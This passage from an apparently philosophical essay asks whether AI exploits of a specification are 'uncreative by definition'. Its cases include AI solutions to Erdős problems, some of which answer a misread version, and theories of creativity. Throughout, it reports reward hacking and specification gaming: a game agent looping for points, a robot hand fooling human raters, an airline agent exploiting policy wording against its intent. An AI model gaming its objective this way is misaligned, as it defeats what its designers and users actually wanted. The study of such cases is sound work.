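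Misreadings don't always make a problem trivial. Problem 75 asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists, and in one of his papers Erdős left out a condition on how many points it may have. Aletheia solved the flawed version, which Feng and colleagues consider non-trivial, but it did so by applying a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020. An answer can also address the intended problem without being new, since most of Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature.

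| Answer | Addresses the intended problem? | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| b = n in Problem 728 | No | Obvious to anyone who tries it |
| Aristotle on Problem 124 | Perhaps not | Possibly new, but at competition level |
| Aletheia on Problem 75 | No | Follows directly from a 2020 theorem |
| Aletheia on Problem 397 | Yes | Variant of a 2012 competition question |
| Aletheia on Problem 1051 | Yes | Apparently new, and of mild interest |

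The first three answers are all weak on novelty, so we can't use them to judge whether missing the author's intent is enough to make an answer uncreative. The boat's loop is a better test because it was both unintended and hard to find by chance.

### Reconstructing an intent

The forum settled on the intended version of Problem 728 only after the first proof had appeared, so the AI's answer helped prompt the standard that people then used to judge it. This may look unfair, because a field that can restate a question after seeing the answer could reject any answer it disliked.

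In this case the suspicion seems unfair. It was reasonable to exclude answers like b = n whoever found them, because hardly anyone would publish a question with such an obvious answer. The agreed version was also definite enough for Barreto to work towards, and the forum accepted the proof that met it, when people merely protecting their field could have changed the question again.

Sometimes there is also written evidence of what Erdős meant. He stated Problem 75 correctly in two other papers, and the 1996 paper contains the harder version of Problem 124. Without such evidence, mathematicians have to rely more on their own sense of what is worth asking. When a problem contained several candidate questions, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

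That is a sensible way to build a difficult benchmark, but a less reliable guide to Erdős's intent. He posed easy problems as well as hard ones, and Quanta Magazine reports that his prizes ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars. If mathematicians always chose the hardest reading, they would partly replace his intent with their own interests, and the designer's intent and the field's judgment would no longer be independent standards.

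### Reasons that others can check

Csikszentmihalyi's systems account makes creativity depend on a field's acceptance, whatever the field's reasons. In the discussion of Problem 124, Bloom gave specific reasons for a modest verdict:

- The solution was short and easy in hindsight.
- It answered the easier of two versions and appeared to leave the harder one untouched.
- The problem might already have appeared in a competition, and so in the AI's training data.
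- It had been open for decades, but probably nobody had tried seriously to solve it.

Others can check each of these claims, and Bloom invited readers to judge the proof's difficulty from a short human account of it. Alexeev agreed that the proof was simple but admired it more. He described it as coming from "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God kept the most beautiful proofs. He and Bloom largely agree about the facts but differ over how much a beautiful answer to an easy question is worth.

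Stated reasons also make a verdict easier to correct. On Christmas Day 2025 Barreto posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an open Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper, and Barreto conceded the mistake. His claim depended on novelty, so the earlier paper refuted it. The robot hand's raters gave no reasons that anyone could check this way.

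Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection of problems for their benchmark "very personal and subjective" and admit that it favours Bloom's own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. The selection is still biased, but because they disclose this, readers who care about other topics can allow for it.

### Famous problems solved as intended

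AI can do more in mathematics than find literal answers. Aletheia produced both intended and unintended answers in the same week, and during 2026 AI systems solved much harder problems in the sense their authors meant.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 research problems that people or AI systems solved that year. It includes a problem only if the solution settled it "with the same quantifiers and scope as posed", which excludes answers to a weaker version. For 55 of the 110, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. Liu reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean.

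Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains 68 conjectures drawn from Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within the benchmark's budget and five across all attempts. One of the five was Problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that no such fraction exists. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

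The best-known case is the unit distance problem, in which Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved his 1946 conjecture about the answer, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended accepting the paper "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Bloom, who had been cautious about Problem 124, counts this disproof among the results that mark a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematics. As with Problem 124, he considered how much attention mathematicians had given the problem. It was famous in its field, and they had already written numerous papers trying to solve it.

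## Whether "uncreative by definition" is a verdict or a stipulation

Bloom's modest verdict on the proof of Problem 124 rested on claims others could check, such as how easy the proof was. Someone who says that exploits are uncreative by definition doesn't need to check anything about them. The claim follows from defining a creative product as one that has value, as judged by the designer's intent, and an exploit as something that fails that intent. If value doesn't belong in the definition of creativity, the claim fails whatever anyone thinks about intent.

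### Creativity without value

Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, argue that value doesn't belong in the definition of creativity. They treat creativity as a trait that people exercise in making things, and give several arguments that it need not produce anything valuable.

One argument is that creative work can lack whatever kind of value a definition might require. The logician Gottlob Frege wrote his *Grundgesetze* to derive mathematics from the laws of logic, but its system was inconsistent. Its failure inspired Bertrand Russell, yet Hills and Bird say Frege would have been just as creative if it had inspired nobody. Girolamo Saccheri's failed attempts in 1733 to prove Euclid's parallel postulate had no good effect on later mathematics, but historians still recognize their creativity. Creative work doesn't have to satisfy its maker either, since Brahms burned many of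 his compositions.

Frege's book failed to do what he wanted it to do. If that doesn't make it uncreative, it is hard to see why failing someone else's purpose should make an exploit uncreative.

Hills and Bird also argue that we can recognize creativity without assessing value. The Britannia Bridge of 1850 carried trains through two wrought-iron tubes, and its builder raised the longest span in that material from 10 metres to 140. We can see that this was creative without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or benefited Anglesey, but we need to know that the tubes could hold a train. The example is a good reason to leave beauty and public benefit out of the definition, but not effectiveness, which is the only kind of value that Runco and Jaeger's version requires.

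Hills and Bird's remaining argument concerns the astronomer William Herschel, who discovered Uranus and infrared radiation. He also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface. Hills and Bird think it unrealistic to attribute his discoveries to creativity and his mistakes to some other trait, when the same powerful imagination produced both.

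Hills and Bird then consider a reply that closely resembles the claim about exploits. Someone who holds that creativity requires value could concede that the same trait produced Herschel's successes and failures, but reserve the word "creative" for the successes, so that the failures are uncreative by definition. They answer that "a creative but hopeless theory" would then sound as contradictory as "a married bachelor", and it doesn't.

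Some dictionary definitions support them. *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) collects several definitions of "creative", including Collins's "characterized by imaginative and usually dubious bending of the rules". The Oxford dictionary has a similar sense for financial strategies. An accountant who follows the wording of a tax law against its purpose is doing something very close to specification gaming, and people call it creative accounting. The phrase may be ironic, so it doesn't prove that people admire the accountant, but it does show that "a creative exploit" is not a contradiction in ordinary English.

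Hills and Bird replace value with imagination. They define creative people as those who have many new ideas that come from the imagination and who are motivated to carry them through. They define imagination broadly, as a search of the space of possibilities, but say that it must represent something. The CoastRunners program searched, but it is doubtful that it represented the possibilities it tried, and repeating one trick in a lagoon hardly counts as having many ideas. So the loop may well fail this definition, though for reasons unrelated to what OpenAI wanted. A program that had learned to race by the same method would have the same trouble. The airline agent fits the definition better, because it described the upgrade as an option in its written reasoning.

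Hills and Bird think creativity tends to produce valuable work only when the maker has good models to learn from and someone has the judgment to select the best ideas. In *Against Creativity*, a companion paper, they add that greater creativity often conflicts with producing value. On this view, an exploit could result from a creative search with poor selection, because a faulty objective determined which ideas survived.

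Weisberg reached a similar conclusion from psychology in 2015. If value is part of the definition, van Gogh became creative after he died, and Meissonier lost some of his creativity when tastes changed. This is awkward for psychologists studying how creative people think, since the list of people to study keeps changing for reasons unrelated to their thinking. Weisberg therefore proposed that a creative product is one made intentionally that is novel, "regardless of whether it is ever of value to anyone". *On the Usefulness of "Value" in the Definition of Creativity* (2018), a commentary in the same journal, recommends that researchers reject the proposal on conceptual and practical grounds. One obvious problem with the proposal is that a deliberate answer of "7,363,474" to the sum 12 + 12 seems to qualify as creative.

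Weisberg's condition concerns the maker's intention, which is easy to confuse with the designer's intent. An accountant who finds a loophole does so intentionally, even though the people who wrote the law didn't intend to leave one. So an exploit can meet the condition if its maker can have intentions. The radio doesn't meet it, because neither Layzell nor the genetic algorithm intended to make a receiver. The algorithm's ordinary oscillators may fail it too, since Layzell intended to get an oscillator but didn't devise any of those circuits.

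In *Improbable Creativity*, the computer scientists Dorin and Korb (2009) also define creativity without relying on how anyone perceives the product's value, and they say that ideas about value have hindered earlier work.

### Original nonsense

The usual argument for requiring value as well as novelty is that novelty alone would make Kant's "original nonsense" count as creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which may be new but doesn't deserve the compliment of being called creative.

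Hills and Bird reply that this shows only that creativity requires something besides novelty, which might be imagination. A string of letters with no content can't have come from the imagination, which always represents something. Nonsense that does have content may be creative to a very small degree. They also doubt that Kant held the view people cite him for. He says elsewhere that taste has to clip the wings of genius, which suggests that genius can produce nonsense without taste to restrain it.

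Gaut defends the value condition, but Wreen (2015), in *Creativity*, quotes his remark that "even original nonsense has some merit over received nonsense", because it shows some intellectual stirring in the speaker and may cause some in the listener. Wreen tests this on his own invention, the "wewber", a sock, a wallet and a food wrapper glued together. He objects that the stirrings behind such a thing may be mere confusion, but he agrees that anything strikingly new has at least a little cognitive value, since it deserves some attention.

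If Gaut and Wreen are right that novelty alone always has some value, though only a little, then a value condition that requires no more than that can't exclude any new exploit. The boat's loop, for example, has held people's attention for ten years. Wreen adds a separate concept of creativity that requires more value. Someone who wants to exclude exploits could adopt that concept, but would still have to explain why the extra value must be value to the designer.

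Wreen's weaker concept excludes some exploits for another reason. He says throwing electronic components into the air in frustration is not creative, even if they land as the first transistor radio, because the maker must at some point aim at the result and use relevant knowledge. The evolved radio fails this test for the same reason it fails Weisberg's.

### "Creative" as a thick concept

Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, argues that Hills and Bird misunderstand what sort of word "creative" is. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. To call Maria dogmatic, for example, is to say that she holds strong beliefs and to criticize how she holds them. If she held them in a good way, we would call her assertive or faithful to her beliefs instead. Sánchez-Dorado thinks "creative" works similarly, describing something as novel and evaluating it as worthy in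 some way.

She adds that the two parts are connected, because a creative product's worth is tied to what is new about it. Being creative is therefore unlike being "gred", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's invented word for being both good and red. A gred mitten is good at warming a hand, but its color has nothing to do with that. The connection between worth and novelty explains why it seemed wrong to combine the robot hand's new trick with the raters' approval of an ordinary grasp.

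Sánchez-Dorado accepts that Herschel's ideas about the Moon were creative. She says they were "valuable-in-a-way", relative to the aims and standards of a community, even though they were false. She says the same of ingenious crimes. People feel uneasy about calling a terrible crime creative and say they have to "admit" it, which she takes as evidence that calling something creative gives it some credit. She also finds it hard to imagine anyone using the word for a crime that was totally ineffective and shed no light on earlier ones.

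She thinks a creative work in science at least shows people their own tradition more clearly. Her example is a hydraulic machine from 1949 that represented an economy with water flowing through tanks and pipes. Few economists built such models afterwards, but the machine made their assumptions visible. The boat's loop arguably did the same for researchers who trained programs on games, by exposing their habit of treating a game's score as a measure of how well someone played. By this standard the loop has a good claim to be creative, although it was useless for racing. The trivial answer to Problem 728 also had some worth because it exposed an unstated assumption, but almost nothing in it was new.

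This sort of worth is too easy to find. If Herschel's inhabited Sun has it, few striking novelties will lack it, and the account comes close to Gaut's view of nonsense. The account also leaves open which community's aims matter, so OpenAI's benchmark builders and people who study faulty rewards could both apply it to the loop and disagree.

### Brainard on both sides

In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard agrees with Hills and Bird that creative work need not be morally good or good overall, but she argues that it always has epistemic value, the kind that knowledge and understanding have. Nikola Tesla believed a mental image might produce a matching image on the retina, so a suitable camera could photograph thoughts. Hills and Bird call the idea worthless. Brainard replies that Tesla came to understand what would be possible if his assumptions were true. Similarly, a creative murderer and a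 detective who creatively anticipates the murderer's next move gain the same understanding, and only its moral value differs.

She also rejects Gaut's view that whether creativity is good in itself depends on whether its product belongs to a good kind. Some electric shock devices are both medical devices and instruments of torture, so an ingenious design can be an excellent example of both a good kind and a bad kind.

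In Brainard's own account, creativity is successful exploration. The explorer acts deliberately, doesn't follow a formula and learns something new. Creativity is therefore a feature of the process first, and of the product only because of how it was made. Suppose we admire a canvas covered in splashes of paint and then learn that it is a cloth a muralist left on the floor. We would probably stop calling it creative, although it looks the same.

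This account doesn't depend on what a designer wanted. If an optimizer could explore, an exploit and an intended solution could come from equally creative exploration, much as the murderer's and the detective's plans do. But Brainard holds that only agents can explore, and she has argued elsewhere that current AI models aren't agents. On this account, then, neither the boat's loop nor Move 37 is creative.

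Her account also locates the value in what the explorer learns, which a critic of exploits may not care about. Someone who calls the loop worthless usually means that it is no use for racing. She and the critic could agree that a person who had discovered the loop would have learned something and still disagree about whether to call it creative.

### Chalmers's method

The philosopher David Chalmers has a method for finding out whether people in such a position disagree about anything besides a word. His 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes* begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, and he doesn't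 if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. His test has three steps:

1. Stop using the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word on which the two sides still disagree, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably was.

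Roughly, a disagreement is part of the original one if settling it either way would also settle the original for reasonable people. It doesn't count if it would settle the original only by telling them what the disputed word means.

Suppose Ruth says the boat's loop is uncreative by definition, and Karl says it is creative. They agree that nobody at OpenAI planned it, that it scored higher than any normal race could, and that it failed to do what the researchers wanted. Now they stop using "creative" and close synonyms such as "inventive". Sánchez-Dorado suspects that even "novel" and "original" carry some approval, so they say only that nobody had seen the loop before.

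Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with new ones that have fixed meanings. For example, "creative₁" could mean new and in line with the designer's intent, and "creative₂" could mean new and high-scoring on the stated objective. Ruth and Karl agree that the loop is creative₂ but not creative₁. If they now have nothing left to argue about, their dispute was only about the word, like the dispute over the squirrel.

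They might still disagree about whether to credit the system. Karl may think the loop shows that the learning algorithm is good at finding strategies people miss, while Ruth thinks the boat found it only because of where the lagoon was placed. They could test this by running the algorithm on other games. But suppose the results convinced Ruth that the algorithm was excellent, and she still called the loop uncreative because the boat hadn't finished the race. Then the question about the algorithm, though real, was separate from their original dispute.

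They could also disagree about whether to keep the solution. They would probably both reject the loop, since it is no use to anyone who wants to measure racing. But Karl may want the airline to let its agents offer the upgrade, and Ruth may want the airline to forbid it. To settle that, they would have to look at what the upgrade costs the airline, what passengers need and what the airline has promised them.

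Whether to reward the search that found an exploit is also a separate question. Popov and colleagues got rid of the flipped brick but kept training arms to stack, using a better reward. Ruth may fear that any reward for exploits will produce more of them, and Karl may fear that punishing every surprise will prevent the next Move 37. Both fears are predictions about training, and both could be right. If Ruth calls the loop uncreative mainly because she thinks people shouldn't reinforce such behaviour, and Karl calls it creative mainly because he thinks they should, then their dispute about creativity is partly a dispute about what to reinforce, and they would do better to argue about that directly.

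Ruth might still object that the loop isn't *really* creative. Chalmers expects this reaction and says that once people agree about everything else, the only remaining question is how a community uses the word or which concept people have in mind. If Ruth and Karl both want to use "creative" as other English speakers do, one of them may be mistaken, and the entry in Collins is some evidence against Ruth. Settling that question wouldn't teach either of them anything more about the boat.

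Sánchez-Dorado's view suggests a more serious objection. If no combination of description and praise can replace "creative", barring the word may leave Ruth and Karl unable to state a real disagreement. Chalmers allows an exception for words this basic. For example, people whose only moral word was "good" could not express real moral disputes if it were barred. But Chalmers thinks such words are rare, and Sánchez-Dorado herself explains the worth of creative science in other terms, such as clarifying a tradition or opening up fruitful research. Ruth and Karl can argue about whether the loop did those things.

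Hills and Bird's dispute with Sánchez-Dorado may be partly verbal. Both sides accept that Herschel's mistakes and some appalling crimes were creative, and they disagree mainly about whether to call what remains in them "value". But they have at least one real disagreement, about whether people give credit when they call something "creative".

*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that calling a philosophical dispute verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. Chalmers says that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. So whether a dispute over "exploits are uncreative" is verbal depends on who is having it. It is verbal between two people who agree on everything else about the exploit and disagree only about the word.

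### Good and bad stipulations

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. A defender of the intent standard could accept this and say that the definition was always a stipulation, chosen because it is useful. Chalmers leaves room for this defence by pointing out that the choice of a word can have serious consequences when the word carries praise or blame, as "torture" does.

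"Creative" is usually praise, so readers who saw the airline agent's upgrade described as "creative problem solving" in an announcement probably took the description as a recommendation. A company could reasonably reserve the word for solutions its customers would want, so that readers don't mistake a loophole for a selling point.

The same stipulation would be a bad one for a researcher comparing search methods, because a method would count as less creative whenever somebody else made a mistake in the reward. A definition based on the stated objective, or one that ignored value altogether, would be more useful.

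Jordanous's procedure, known as SPECS, makes people commit themselves to such a choice before they see the results. She designed it for researchers who build programs to write music, stories and so on, and who often called their programs creative without testing them. It has three steps:

1. State what creativity means in general, and then which aspects of it matter most in the field where the program works.
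2. Turn that definition into separate standards.
3. Test the program against each standard and report the results.

For the general definition, she recommends 14 components. To find them, she compared academic papers about creativity with papers on other subjects, identified 694 words that were unusually common in the creativity papers, and grouped those words by meaning. Value is only one component. Others include originality, domain competence, and independence and freedom. Her description of value combines being useful, winning recognition from others and suiting the domain. Anyone evaluating an exploit would have to separate these, because EURISKO's fleet won a tournament but would not have suited a real navy.

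To test SPECS, Jordanous compared four programs that improvise music. She asked 34 people, most of them musicians, about creativity in improvisation to weight the components for that field. GenJam rated most creative overall, but she thought the detailed feedback on each program's strengths and weaknesses was more important. She also found that people struggled to judge the programs' creativity without a definition.

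SPECS is useful for exploits because it doesn't require an overall score. An evaluator could report that the loop did well on originality but failed on value, defined as finishing the race, and Ruth and Karl could both accept the report. Simonton's formula would reduce the same findings to a single score of zero. *Defining Creativity*, another of his papers, argues that any definition of creative ideas also needs a definition of uncreative ones. This helps here because "uncreative" could mean that the loop was obvious, predictable or useless, and only the last concerns intent.

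Stating the standard in advance also changes the role of the definition. Suppose the evaluator announces that value means finishing the race and then runs the program. "This program's behaviour was uncreative by our definition" is then a result, because the boat might have finished. "Exploits are uncreative by definition" can't be the result of any test, because nobody calls a behaviour an exploit until they know it has failed to do what the designer intended. The evaluator learns something by finding that the behaviour is an exploit, but nothing more by calling it uncreative.

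The order of the steps also keeps admirers and critics from choosing a standard to suit the result. Jordanous worries about this kind of bias because researchers often test their own programs. In her earlier survey of 75 systems, people other than the makers had evaluated only 25.

But SPECS leaves the choice of definition to researchers. It requires them to state and justify one, so two laboratories could follow it while using opposite standards of value. Jordanous (2022) reports that measures based only on a program's output were once popular but are now uncommon, partly because critics objected that they ignored how the program worked. A definition that calls an exploit uncreative because of what its designer wanted also ignores how the program worked.

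### Reasons that don't assume the intent standard

The claim would be a verdict on exploits if its defenders had independent reasons for judging them by the designer's intent. One possible reason is that an optimizer has no purposes of its own, so we have to judge its products by people's purposes. That is plausible, but it doesn't single out the designer. The airline's passenger also had a purpose, and so did Lenat when he entered a game that other people had designed. A defender could add that whoever starts and directs a search has a special claim on its results. That would favour Layzell over a passing radio enthusiast, but it would also favour DeepMind over Erdős, who wrote the problems and never ran Aletheia.

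Evidence about how people use the word would be another kind of reason. Researchers could show everyone the same video of an arm turning over a Lego brick, tell half of them that its makers wanted the brick stacked and the other half that they wanted it upside down, and ask how creative the arm's solution was. If the first group gave lower ratings but found the movement just as surprising, people would be taking intent into account when they apply the word. The result could go either way, so this would be a test. But as Chalmers would point out, we would learn about the people giving the ratings, not about the arm.

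A better reason would connect the designer's intent to something people already care about in creative work. Exploits are often easier to find than the solutions their designers wanted, and this was probably true of the flipped brick and the hovering hand. If it were generally true, exploits would tend to be less original, and a critic could say so without mentioning value. But Krakovna and colleagues expect better algorithms to find more intricate exploits, which would weaken the pattern.

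Exploits may also be more fragile than intended solutions. The boat needed a lagoon with targets in the right places, the sliding robot needed a bug in its simulator, and the radio needed computers nearby. People have good reason to prefer solutions that keep working when their surroundings change, whether or not the designer intended them. If most exploits stopped working after small changes and most intended solutions didn't, that would be a reason to rate exploits lower as a group. There would still be exceptions. The airline upgrade works under any policy that contains the same two clauses, while some of Layzell's genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron.
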